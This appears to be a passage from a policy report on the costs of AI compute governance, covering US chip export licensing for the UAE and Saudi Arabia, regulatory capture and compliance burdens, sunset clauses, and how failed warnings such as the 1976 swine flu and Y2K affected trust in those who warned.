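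Domestic chip programmes are also poor evidence that the rule drove partners away, because many of these programmes predate the rule. The European Parliament approved support for the EU's chip industry in 2023, and India began subsidising chipmaking in 2021. An Indian minister spoke in early 2025 of developing a domestic AI chip within three to five years, but India had many other reasons to want one.

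CSIS thought the Trump administration would more likely than not keep and expand the rule, but that prediction was wrong. CSIS's forecasts of how countries would respond to years of caps remain untested.

### What the Gulf wanted and what it offered

The UAE and Saudi Arabia had a longer-running complaint. Since 2023, the United States had required licences to export advanced AI chips to either country, while most of Europe could buy them freely. Both had cheap energy and state money to invest, and wanted to become major suppliers of computing power.

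During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Hancock (2026) writes in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* that it will be the largest facility of its kind outside the United States. G42, an AI company backed by Abu Dhabi, is developing the first gigawatt with American partners. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, said in November 2025 that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips.

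The UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and Saudi Arabia raised its own pledge from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion. These figures deserve some scepticism. The Emirati pledge averages $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the country's annual output, and both governments would have invested heavily in America without any chip deal.

The Federal Register notice *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) values the UAE's direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. That would put the UAE ahead of Japan, the largest direct investor in official US statistics. The figure presumably includes pledges or shareholdings that the statistics leave out.

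The Commerce Department took six months after Trump's visit to authorise up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain. Humain's allocation was about 6 per cent of what it said it wanted, but more than two and a half times the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for an entire country.

The authorisations came with conditions. G42 would run its chips under a security and compliance system approved under American guidelines, according to AI Spectrum India's *G42 receives U.S. approval for advanced AI chip exports*. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would match in the United States whatever it built in the UAE.

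### The Gulf in late 2026

In July 2026, BIS stopped requiring licences for AI chips going to the UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies and their subsidiaries. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence or individual approval. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, connects the change to Emirati commitments to protect American technology.

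G42 and Core42's exemption expires on 6 April 2027, and to keep it they must either become American companies or apply again. This gives Washington considerable influence over the ownership of two foreign companies, though whether it makes the chips safer depends on what changes in practice.

Better chip security was only one reason for the decision. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) also cites the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support for American security interests, including a military operation. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* describes the change as a reward for help in the war with Iran. By then, Washington could trade chip access for help on unrelated matters.

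The same notice promised favourable treatment for licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and wanted the Commerce Secretary to testify about it. Discretion over licences makes it hard to dismiss the suspicion that the investment influenced the rule, although the connection does not prove it.

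Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that critics also fear G42 could rent its computing power to China. Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disputes some of the criticism and argues that the upgrade will strengthen AI security. His company benefits directly from the change, so independent inspections would be more persuasive than his assurances.

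Saudi Arabia did not get the same upgrade, but Humain is still expanding. In October it announced plans with Nvidia for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts of capacity. An unnamed American customer will use 50 of those megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Large deployments should begin in mid-2027.

In mid-November, Gulf governments' immediate worry was that Washington might slow its approvals. Jensen Huang had just stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive, and members of Congress were using the turmoil to argue for tighter chip controls. Analysts told Hancock that existing contracts were probably safe, but that Nvidia might become more cautious about new ones.

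### Did licensing push partners towards China?

So far, the evidence from the Gulf mostly suggests that export licensing has drawn partners closer to the United States. After Washington began requiring licences for advanced chip exports to the region in 2023, G42 sold its holdings in Chinese companies and said it was phasing out Chinese hardware. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, backed by security assurances to the US and UAE governments. G42 might have moved closer to Microsoft anyway, but losing access to Nvidia's chips would have ruined its plans, so licensing very likely strengthened Washington's position.

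Saudi Arabia has diversified its suppliers but still buys from American companies. By August 2026 Humain was running AMD chips with Cisco networking equipment, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Buying from AMD gives Humain some protection against an Nvidia shortage but none against US export restrictions, because the Commerce Department controls exports by both companies.

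Washington's bargaining power depended on the lack of a good alternative to American chips. CSIS quotes an estimate that Nvidia's most advanced chip was 5.6 to 8 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910B. Huawei also had few chips to spare. Estimates of how many it could make in 2025 ranged from 200,000, given to Congress by an American official, to 1.8 million, from a research firm cited by CSIS. The higher figure includes some chips made earlier, and even at that level CSIS expected China to serve its own companies first.

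If Chinese chips improve and become plentiful, the same licensing conditions could drive customers away. The Gulf deals therefore show that conditions worked from 2024 to 2026, but not that they will always work. The deals also don't show what would have happened if the United States had kept refusing or delaying approvals instead of granting them more readily.

Security commitments and investment can count as co-benefits only to the extent that licensing caused them. If an Emirati fund builds a data centre in Texas instead of Germany, America gains and Germany loses, so a worldwide tally should count little of the investment. The fund also keeps the profits, so America's gain is much smaller than the amount invested.

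### How resentment becomes expensive

A government's annoyance is costly only if buyers have to wait, or if governments and companies change what they buy and whom they help.

Delay is the simplest cost to estimate. Suppose a $1 billion data centre stands empty for six months because its owner is waiting for a chip licence. At 8 per cent interest, the owner pays $40 million in interest on a building it can't use. While chips are scarce, another customer probably uses them in the meantime, so the world loses the use of the building but not much computing power.

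The official paperwork estimate leaves out almost all of the cost of this friction. BIS expected its July 2026 rule to eliminate about 50 licence applications a year, saving 25 hours and $950. It also expected buyers to spend more time on the forms for licence exceptions, so total paperwork could even increase. The UAE negotiated for years and surely had more at stake than these savings.

Diversifying suppliers costs more if the alternatives are worse. Suppose a government planning to spend $10 billion on chips spends $1 billion of it on domestic or Chinese alternatives, in case it is cut off from American chips. If that money buys half as much computing power as it would from Nvidia, the country loses $500 million worth of computing power. American chipmakers also lose $1 billion in sales if they can't sell those chips to anyone else. The alternative chips are also harder for Washington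 to control in an emergency, which is a further problem for compute governance.

CSIS thinks a slow drift of this kind is more likely than an open break with Washington. It imagines second-tier countries pooling their resources to design adequate chips of their own, or relying on efficient open models, many of them Chinese. If no crisis came, part of the money spent duplicating American technology would be wasted, though competition might eventually make chips cheaper.

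Cooperation on other matters could suffer too. PISM's *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, from a Polish foreign-affairs institute, warned that unequal access could cause tension within the EU and strain its technology cooperation with the United States. Export enforcement also relies on foreign help. BIS keeps an officer in the UAE and works with local authorities to catch illegal shipments, and an offended government could become less willing to help. There is no good evidence that any partner has reduced such help over chips. Malaysia instead increased its help in July 2025, when it began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips.

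Doubt about future supply may last longest because it remains after a rule is repealed. In the 18 months from January 2025, the United States announced worldwide caps, withdrew them, negotiated individual deals and changed the UAE's status. A buyer making a ten-year plan for a data centre has to consider what the next administration might do. Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the AI Center at the Swiss university EPFL, told Swissinfo that planning chip purchases was impossible without knowing whether orders would arrive.

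Concern about AI safety accounts for part of this friction. The Diffusion Rule was mainly meant to keep chips and models from China, but BIS also wanted to reduce the risks of "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models. The rule is therefore somewhat closer to an AI safety measure than the controls on sales to China are. The later Gulf deals had more to do with commerce, China and Iran, so most of the friction over them would probably have arisen without any concern about AI safety.

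### The case for access with conditions

Defenders of the tiered approach compare it with case-by-case licensing rather than with free trade. By that comparison, the Diffusion Rule was better for some buyers. CSIS points out that buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, who had needed a licence for any advanced chip, could have placed small orders without one under the rule. They would also have known roughly how much they could buy over three years.

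The company allowances support this defence. After a negotiation between governments, G42 eventually received 35,000 GB300s, equal to about 132,000 H100s by CSIS's conversion. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed an approved company a similar amount, the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 and 270,000 by the end of 2026. A published route might have got G42 the chips sooner and with less suspicion of favouritism.

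This advantage has limits. Companies using that route would have needed approval from four federal departments, and CSIS feared that even short delays could leave specialised buildings empty. A cap can also be worse than case-by-case licensing for a country with ambitious plans, because officials must refuse good applications once the cap is reached.

CSIS proposed keeping the tiers but giving countries with large investments a higher allowance, faster approvals and clear requirements for moving up a tier. The Trump administration has put more emphasis on promoting exports. *Promoting the Stack*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a programme to sell packages of American AI technology abroad, and identifies faster licensing as one of the most valuable things the programme could offer. Faster licensing is valuable only to buyers who need a licence, so its value also reflects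 how much the requirement burdens them.

### Ranking or licensing?

Comparing the rules before, during and after the Diffusion Rule helps separate friction caused by ranking countries from friction caused by licensing. This table covers an ordinary buyer headquartered in each country:

| Buyer's country | Before January 2025 | Under the Diffusion Rule | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Japan | No licence | Nearly unrestricted | No licence |
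| Poland, Switzerland, India, Israel, Malaysia | No licence | National cap | No licence |
| Saudi Arabia | Licence | National cap | Licence |
| UAE | Licence | National cap | Licence, unless approved |

The November 2026 rule on remote access has since added licence requirements for five more countries.

In Poland and the Baltic states, the tier ranking caused nearly all the friction. Poland was using less than a tenth of its allowance, and its officials mainly wanted to know why they were in the second tier. Switzerland objected to its rank and to the limit on future purchases. The size of the cap probably mattered more to Malaysia and India, since both had plans that would have exceeded it. The United States could have avoided all of this friction by regulating large purchases without assigning every country a tier.

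Licensing caused most of the friction in the Gulf. The UAE and Saudi Arabia faced delays both before the Diffusion Rule existed and after it was rescinded. Ranking countries more fairly would not have shortened the wait for a government that wanted hundreds of thousands of chips and needed US permission for each large order. Faster decisions would help, but officials need some time to review orders.

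The July 2026 rule reduced friction by approving companies by name, which is more precise than capping a whole country. But it also puts the UAE ahead of Saudi Arabia, which may have created new friction. Applying the same security standard to companies in every non-embargoed country would avoid much of this. Some countries would still do worse, because a company's promises are less reliable where customs officers rarely inspect shipments. But their governments would know what they had to improve, which Poland could not find out in January 2025.

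## Advantages for incumbents, and rules that outlast their purpose

When the United States approves chip buyers by name, as it now does in the UAE, it gives those buyers an advantage over their competitors. A rule can have a similar effect without naming anyone, because small companies find it harder to comply. Companies that benefit from a rule have a reason to defend it, even if the danger it was meant to address never appears.

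### The same bill for every company

Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, argue that the fixed costs of legal review and documentation, which are the same for a company of any size, keep small firms out of AI. Their research centre takes money from companies with a stake in such rules, but the arithmetic is easy to check. This table applies the Bureau of Industry and Security's higher estimate for cloud identity checks, $93,500 per provider per year, to three invented companies that each keep 10 per cent of revenue as profit.

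| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 9.4% | 94% |
| $100 million | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| $100 billion | 0.0001% | 0.001% |

The smallest company can't easily recover the money by raising its prices, because its large rivals' costs have barely changed. If ten of the smallest companies closed and half their business moved to one large provider, that provider would gain $500,000 in profit, more than five times its compliance bill.

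Compliance costs grow with company size, but more slowly than revenue. ITPro's *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies* cites survey evidence on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Compliance typically cost small and medium-sized companies $1.7 million and large ones $70 million, about 41 times as much. A large company with 1,000 times the revenue of a smaller one would therefore spend about 1/24 as large a share of its revenue on compliance.

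### Favoured status for large clouds

The AI Diffusion Rule would have given large American cloud companies a more direct advantage. It capped chip sales to each second-tier country, but chips that a company with "universal" trusted status installed there did not count toward the cap. An American company with this status had to keep at least half its AI computing power in the United States and at least 75 per cent in first-tier countries. It could put no more than 7 per cent in any one second-tier country.

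In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) expected Microsoft, Google and Amazon to qualify easily because so many of their data centres were already in the United States. The percentage limits also let bigger companies put more chips abroad. A company with the equivalent of 1 million H100s could have put 70,000 in Malaysia, while one with 20,000 could have put only 1,400 there.

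Cloud companies based in the second tier could not get universal status. They had to seek approval separately for each country, under criteria that filled more than two pages of the Federal Register, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025). They would also have had to give the US government a list of their customers, which companies with universal status would not have had to do.

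Patel and colleagues call the rule "effectively regulatory capture" by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. Patel and colleagues show that the rule favoured the three companies, but not that the companies wrote it. Microsoft's plans for Malaysia would have taken the company up to the 7 per cent limit, and in February 2025 it asked the Trump administration to remove the numerical caps.

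Being large did not guarantee an advantage either. Oracle was far over the limits, while Patel and colleagues expected the largest of the newer cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, to be unaffected. Smaller foreign companies had the most to lose. The Commerce Department rescinded the rule before anyone had to comply, so there is no record of how many customers these companies would have lost.

### What happened under European privacy law

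The GDPR took effect in May 2018, and economists have since studied whether it helped large companies at the expense of small ones. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites in 2018, appearing to each as a visitor from France. They recorded which outside vendors supplied each site with advertising, audience measurement and other services.

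A week after the law took effect, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down from 14.5. Sites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. When a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's, and dropped only one of them, it kept Google's 99 per cent of the time.

As a result, the market became more concentrated. The economists measured this with a standard index that adds up the squares of companies' market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. For the market as a whole, the index rose by 17 per cent, from 146 to 171, which is still very low. By the end of 2018 it had returned to its earlier level, except in advertising, where it was still 6.3 per cent higher.

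Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group, because the law also affected how foreign sites treated European visitors, so they relied most on the change over the first week. The later recovery may be partly due to weak enforcement, since regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020.

The study suggests that customers can make a market more concentrated by choosing suppliers they expect to comply with the law. A company worried about a new cloud rule might move to Amazon for the same reason, even if a smaller provider complied fully.

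The evidence on new products is more dramatic and more disputed. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47 per cent.

The apps that disappeared had few users, so losing them probably did little harm. The apps that were never launched mattered more, because the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Developers evidently couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the law prevented some successful apps along with the weak ones.

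Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, attribute most of the disappearances to Google, which was clearing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at about the same time. The store's total fell by 116,654 in a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store had no similar drop.

The fall in new apps is harder to explain this way, because it happened on Apple's store too. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers suggest that the law had a real effect, though probably a smaller one than the store data imply, but the survey missed developers who had already quit.

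*GDPR* (2025), by the French privacy regulator CNIL, accepts that large companies find compliance easier. It warns against applying results from online advertising to the whole economy, and cites a 2024 estimate that European technology companies' profits fell by only 2.1 per cent. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) estimated the average fall at 8 per cent across all industries, and at nearly twice that for small technology companies. CNIL enforces the GDPR, so it has some reason to prefer the lower figure.

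### When exemptions fail

The GDPR applies to almost every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, so it is a better guide to the broad cloud proposal than to rules for models above 10^26 FLOP, which small companies do not have to follow. That exemption mostly removes the worry that reporting duties would hurt competition, because the price of the chips is a much bigger barrier to new competitors than the paperwork.

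Small companies get no exemption if a rule has no threshold, and a fixed threshold exempts fewer of them each year if computing keeps getting cheaper. Large companies may also pass their duties on to smaller ones. For example, a cloud provider that has to account for its customers might require the same checks in its contracts with every reseller, however small.

Exemptions also don't help a medium-sized company just above the threshold, which may be the market leader's most serious challenger. This hardly matters if the only duty is to file a report. But if developers needed government approval before releasing a model, the market leader could keep selling its existing model while the challenger waited. At 8 per cent interest, a 90-day wait after a $139 million training run would cost the challenger about $2.7 million, and losing customers in the meantime could cost it far more.

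### Are AI companies trying to shut out rivals?

Some of the companies that would have to follow AI rules have asked for them. Winter and Bullock report that some leading developers have requested mandatory audits, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed a larger government role in testing models. Amodei wants federal rules for all frontier AI companies. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

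Critics on both the right and the left distrust these requests. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless the company's revenue keeps growing at a radical pace. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks regulation is necessary but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

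David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, said in July that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", according to ChinaTechNews's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He was arguing about open models from China, and feared that calling them products of intellectual property theft would scare American developers away. Two American companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

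Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks asked in September why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. A company that sincerely wants a slowdown could reasonably answer that it would lose customers to its rivals if it slowed down alone, and that antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree on a common pace. But a company that merely wanted the government to restrain its rivals could give the same answer, so we can't determine a company's motive from its public statements.

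Rules that apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue would do little to shut out startups. Restrictions on China's access to chips, or on open models, would do much more to weaken a leading developer's competitors. Anthropic would probably benefit from the chip restrictions, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports.

That doesn't make the restrictions wrong, but legislators should also hear the case for them from people with nothing to gain. The same caution applies to the critics. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and startups save a lot of money by building on free models.

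### Why rules outlast their reasons

An agency that runs a rule has staff and a budget to protect, and consultants and software companies earn money by helping others comply. Johnson and colleagues found that websites' use of privacy-compliance vendors more than doubled in the six months after the GDPR took effect, though from a very low base. Companies that have already paid to comply may also want to keep a rule that new competitors would have to pay to follow. Each customer who would gain from repeal has too little at stake to campaign for it.

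Repeal also takes legislative time. Winter and Bullock warn that regulation is harder to change than people expect, and point out that only 27 bills became US law in 2023.

How long a rule lasts can affect its total cost as much as its annual cost does. Economists discount future costs because money set aside today can earn a return. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, a $1 payment due in a year costs about 93 cents today. This table applies two discount rates to the Bureau's upper estimate for cloud identity checks, $171.7 million a year.

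| Time in force | Present value at 7% | Present value at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $0.7 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 10 years | $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 20 years | $1.8 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Permanent | $2.5 billion | $5.7 billion |

If everyone realised after ten years that the rule was unnecessary, but it was never repealed, keeping it would cost about another $1.25 billion at a 7 per cent discount rate and more than $4 billion at 3 per cent. These figures are probably too high, because they use the Bureau's upper estimate, but the proportions would be the same for any constant annual cost.

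The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 has outlived its purpose. It required manufacturers of digital audio recorders to limit copying and pay royalties to the music industry. Winter and Bullock note that personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. Congress has never repealed the Act, probably because so few people buy the devices it covers that nobody has much reason to try.

Airline regulation was far more expensive, and Congress did end it. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. In forty years it let no new company join the major national airlines. Most established airlines opposed reform, but Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978, and the Board closed at the end of 1984.

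Several US compute rules have ended much sooner. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order after 15 months, and the Commerce Department rescinded the Diffusion Rule after four months. Both were executive actions, which a new president can undo without Congress. The chip controls of October 2022 were also executive actions, but they have lasted more than four years because both parties want to restrain China. State reporting laws would be harder to remove, as would the Chip Security Act if Congress passes it.

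### Giving the government a hammer

A government that has built a system for regulating AI may be more likely to use it. Winter and Bullock call this objection "giving the government a hammer", because officials who have the power to regulate may start to imagine problems that call for it. They consider the concern legitimate and accept that some abuse is possible.

They reply that keeping regulators weak is a short-sighted way to prevent overregulation, because a well-informed government can respond to an emergency less heavy-handedly. They would rely on Congress and the White House to supervise the agencies. Most of the measures they recommend, such as reports, whistleblower protection and testing, increase what the government knows without giving it much power to forbid things.

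They deliberately left out broader emergency powers. As a warning, they cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for use against foreign adversaries and in wartime to punish an American company over a contract negotiation.

The reply is fairly convincing for reporting duties, but it doesn't cover export licences, which let officials block sales from the first day and which the US government has already used as leverage in unrelated matters. The Anthropic dispute also weakens the case for relying on White House oversight, since the executive branch itself appears to have misused its powers.

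Even a reporting duty could have a hidden cost of this kind. Suppose, using invented figures, that it raised by 5 percentage points the chance of an unnecessary rule that costs $1 billion a year. The expected cost would be $50 million a year, about four times the highest estimate for the paperwork in the 2024 proposal. But good reports could also reassure officials and make an unnecessary rule less likely, so the hidden cost might instead be a saving.

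### Expiry dates, reviews and adjustable thresholds

Winter and Bullock acknowledge that most of their proposals would be redundant if AI progress stalled. A sunset clause would end such measures on a set date unless the legislature renewed them. Supporters would then have to win a vote to keep a measure, rather than critics having to win one to repeal it.

Fruits and colleagues want expiry dates and regular reviews in all future AI regulations. They would also prefer governments to wait before regulating, so that they can learn more while keeping their options open. A reliable expiry date would weaken this argument for waiting by making a rule easier to undo.

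An expiry date does not always end a rule. The US federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, at the end of its ten-year term, because Congress did not renew it. But in 2006 Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 Patriot Act surveillance powers that were due to expire.

Fruits and colleagues offer a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight as a model. The law temporarily barred most federal rules on passenger safety, unless a serious incident occurred, so that regulators could first learn from real flights. The ban was due to end in 2012, but Congress has repeatedly extended it, most recently to 2028.

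An expiry date could also leave the country unprotected if Congress were deadlocked as a danger grew. A shorter life also raises the yearly cost of setting up to comply. The $1 million identity system that one small cloud provider described would cost about $133,000 a year over ten years, but about $228,000 a year over five.

These drawbacks are easier to accept for an expensive rule. Ending the broad identity checks after five years would save about $1.7 billion compared with keeping them permanently, using the Bureau's upper estimate and a 7 per cent discount rate. Ending the 2024 reporting duty after five years would save at most about $124 million, which may not be worth the risk of a lapse.

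Scheduled reviews avoid that risk, but agencies can treat them as a formality. Since 1980, US agencies have had to review a rule within ten years of issuing it if it significantly affects many small businesses, and the Government Accountability Office has found that they do so inconsistently. A review would be less of a formality if somebody outside the agency compared the rule's actual costs with the original estimate.

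An adjustable threshold could keep small companies exempt as computing gets cheaper. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update it, and early versions of California's SB 1047 allowed something similar. Legislators probably added the $100 million cost test to reassure startups that only very large businesses would have to comply.

The startups had reason to worry, because an agency that can raise a threshold can usually lower it too. Letting only the legislature lower the threshold would help protect them, just as it would help keep identity checks from expanding, but it would slow the response if smaller models became dangerous.

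Winter and Bullock also suggest rules that take effect only after a specified event. For example, stricter duties might begin once a model showed dangerous abilities in a test. If no model ever did, companies would pay for little beyond the testing and some preparation. Choosing the event is difficult, because a poor choice could impose the duties when there was no danger or fail to impose them in a crisis.

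## The credibility of AI safety advocates if the danger never comes

People who campaign for a costly precaution ask the public to trust them about a danger that isn't yet visible. If the danger never appears, the public may be slower to believe their next warning, even if it is correct.

### How a failed warning uses up trust

Suppose a voter thinks AI safety advocates are equally likely to be good judges of danger or habitual alarmists. The voter expects 80 per cent of a good judge's confident warnings to come true, but only 10 per cent of an alarmist's. The voter should put the chance that the advocates are good judges at about 18 per cent after one confident warning fails, and at about 5 per cent after a second fails.

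Voters may trust AI safety advocates less if the disaster they warned about never comes. This is reasonable if the danger was never there. But voters would also see no disaster if precautions had prevented one, so they may also discount advocates who were right. Advocates can claim credit for any period without a disaster, which gives sceptics good reason to ignore the claim. Only a few companies in a few countries train the most capable AI systems, so there may be no place without precautions to compare against to test it.

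Distrust of AI safety advocates after a false alarm harms society only if a later warning is correct. Otherwise, it mainly harms the advocates' careers. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 5 per cent chance of a real danger later, that the false alarm makes governments 20 percentage points less likely to act on it, and that acting would save $10 billion. The expected cost of the lost trust is then $100 million, about eight times the highest estimate for a year of paperwork under the 2024 reporting proposal.

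### The epidemic of 1976

In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. Some experts feared a repeat of the 1918 flu, the deadliest on record. David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), urged the government to vaccinate the whole population. President Ford announced the programme in March, and Congress provided $135 million.

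Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) reconstructed the vaccination decision for the next administration's health secretary. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people, twice as many as in any previous flu season. On 16 December the government suspended it to investigate cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which causes paralysis and is occasionally fatal. Mass vaccination did not resume, and the epidemic never came. The report's closing chapter, *Reflections*, puts the risk at about one death per two million people vaccinated, which implies roughly 20 deaths.

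The effect on trust depended on the audience. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the general public's attitude had changed little, and might even have improved because millions of people had now heard of flu vaccines, though they admitted that nobody had good information about this. Doctors, journalists and members of Congress overwhelmingly remembered the programme as a "fiasco" or worse.

A television science reporter said that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists considered above suspicion, and that it had now "lost its innocence". *Reflections* predicts that critics would almost surely accuse the agency of crying wolf when it next proposed something new in preventive medicine. But the government kept using flu vaccines. It released them again for people at high risk in early 1977, and by 1978 it was considering a permanent flu vaccination programme.

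This is a worrying precedent for compute governance, which also depends on a small audience of legislators, officials and journalists. But the side effects, delays and legal disputes also damaged the CDC's reputation. The CDC would probably have lost less trust if the epidemic had never come but the vaccine had been harmless.

The advisers had hardly considered this outcome. One of them, Reuel Stallones, described their reasoning as a grid of four cases, with or without a pandemic and with or without a programme. They saw avoidable harm only in a pandemic without a programme. They counted a programme without a pandemic, which is what happened, as a success for public health.

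### Did the year-2000 repairs prevent a disaster?

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Fears that banks, power stations and aircraft would fail led to a repair effort that cost an estimated $100 billion in the United States and between about $300 billion and $500 billion worldwide. On 1 January 2000 there were hundreds of minor faults but no serious disruption.

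*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, judged the American spending necessary. But the economist John Quiggin, who had publicly doubted the danger beforehand, argues in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that most of the money spent specifically on the problem was wasted. He thinks organisations should have fixed only their most critical systems in advance and repaired the rest only if they failed.

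Quiggin's best evidence comes from countries that did little to prepare for Y2K. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and most of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around the new year. Yet none of these countries suffered serious failures.

The Senate committee was somewhat surprised by this too. It suggested that late starters had borrowed American tools and experience, that multinational companies had fixed systems abroad, and that extra staff had stood by to run services manually. It also noted that many people considered the United States far more dependent on computers. Quiggin replies that Italy had computers everywhere too, and that countries with older systems should have had more trouble. If borrowing solutions worked so well, Australia could have saved much of its A$12 billion by doing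 the same.

Some estimates of the waste differ less than one might expect given the argument over it. Leon Kappelman, a professor who had worked on the preparations, told Slate in 2009 that 80 to 90 per cent of the money was well spent. According to Barton in the *New Zealand Herald*, the research company IDC estimated that overstating the problem cost $70 billion, about 22 per cent of the $320 billion it estimated was spent worldwide. New Zealand's readiness commission rejected IDC's reasoning because it relied on comparisons with less computerised countries, such as Russia and Vietnam.

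Both sides probably have a point. In *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years later, a software engineer who had worked on pathology laboratories' systems replied to Quiggin and described finding faults that would have delayed urgent tests. Quiggin recalls an official recommendation to check whether microwave ovens were ready for the new year.

New evidence came too late to save much money. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips built into other equipment to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a rate of 0.001 per cent.

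In a 2000 survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers, 63 per cent said the Y2K problem had been mostly hype. But no single institution took the blame the way the CDC had after the swine flu campaign. Slate reports that technology managers became more influential within their companies, and the repairs left many organisations with newer systems and their first complete list of the computers they owned. AI safety advocates would be easier to blame, because there are fewer of them and journalists know their names.

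### What tornado warnings show about false alarms

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so researchers can test whether people start ignoring them. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in parts of the country with different false alarm rates. It used a statistical model to account for other influences, such as storm strength.

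"False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties" (2009) found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the local false-alarm rate, a typical difference between areas, raised expected tornado deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* reached a more reassuring conclusion from four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their impressions did not match the false-alarm rates in their counties. Those rates also did not predict whether people said they would take shelter.

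One study used survey answers, and the other used deaths and injuries. People may say they would take shelter and then not do it, whereas casualty counts don't depend on self-reports. But Simmons and Sutter could not see whether the victims had ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways. The cry-wolf effect is probably real, but smaller and less consistent than in the fable.

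In an experiment published in 2015, the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested ways to reduce the effect. Participants received a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm, then decided whether to salt a town's roads. Making false alarms slightly rarer did not significantly change how often they followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast made them follow the advice more often and improved their decisions.

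Weather warnings are only a rough guide to AI policy. Taking shelter from a tornado takes half an hour, and people in stormy areas hear enough warnings to learn how reliable they are. AI safety advocates are asking for expensive measures against a danger that has never occurred.

### From GPT-2 to the warnings of 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write passable paragraphs, but withheld the largest version. It worried that people would use the program for fake news, spam and impersonation. It then released larger and larger versions, ending with the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

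When OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, critics accused it of seeking publicity and making its work harder for other researchers to check. Two graduate students released their own copy of the full model that August, so the delay could have kept the technology from the public for only a few months. Supporters saw the delay as a chance to practice for more dangerous systems while little was at stake.

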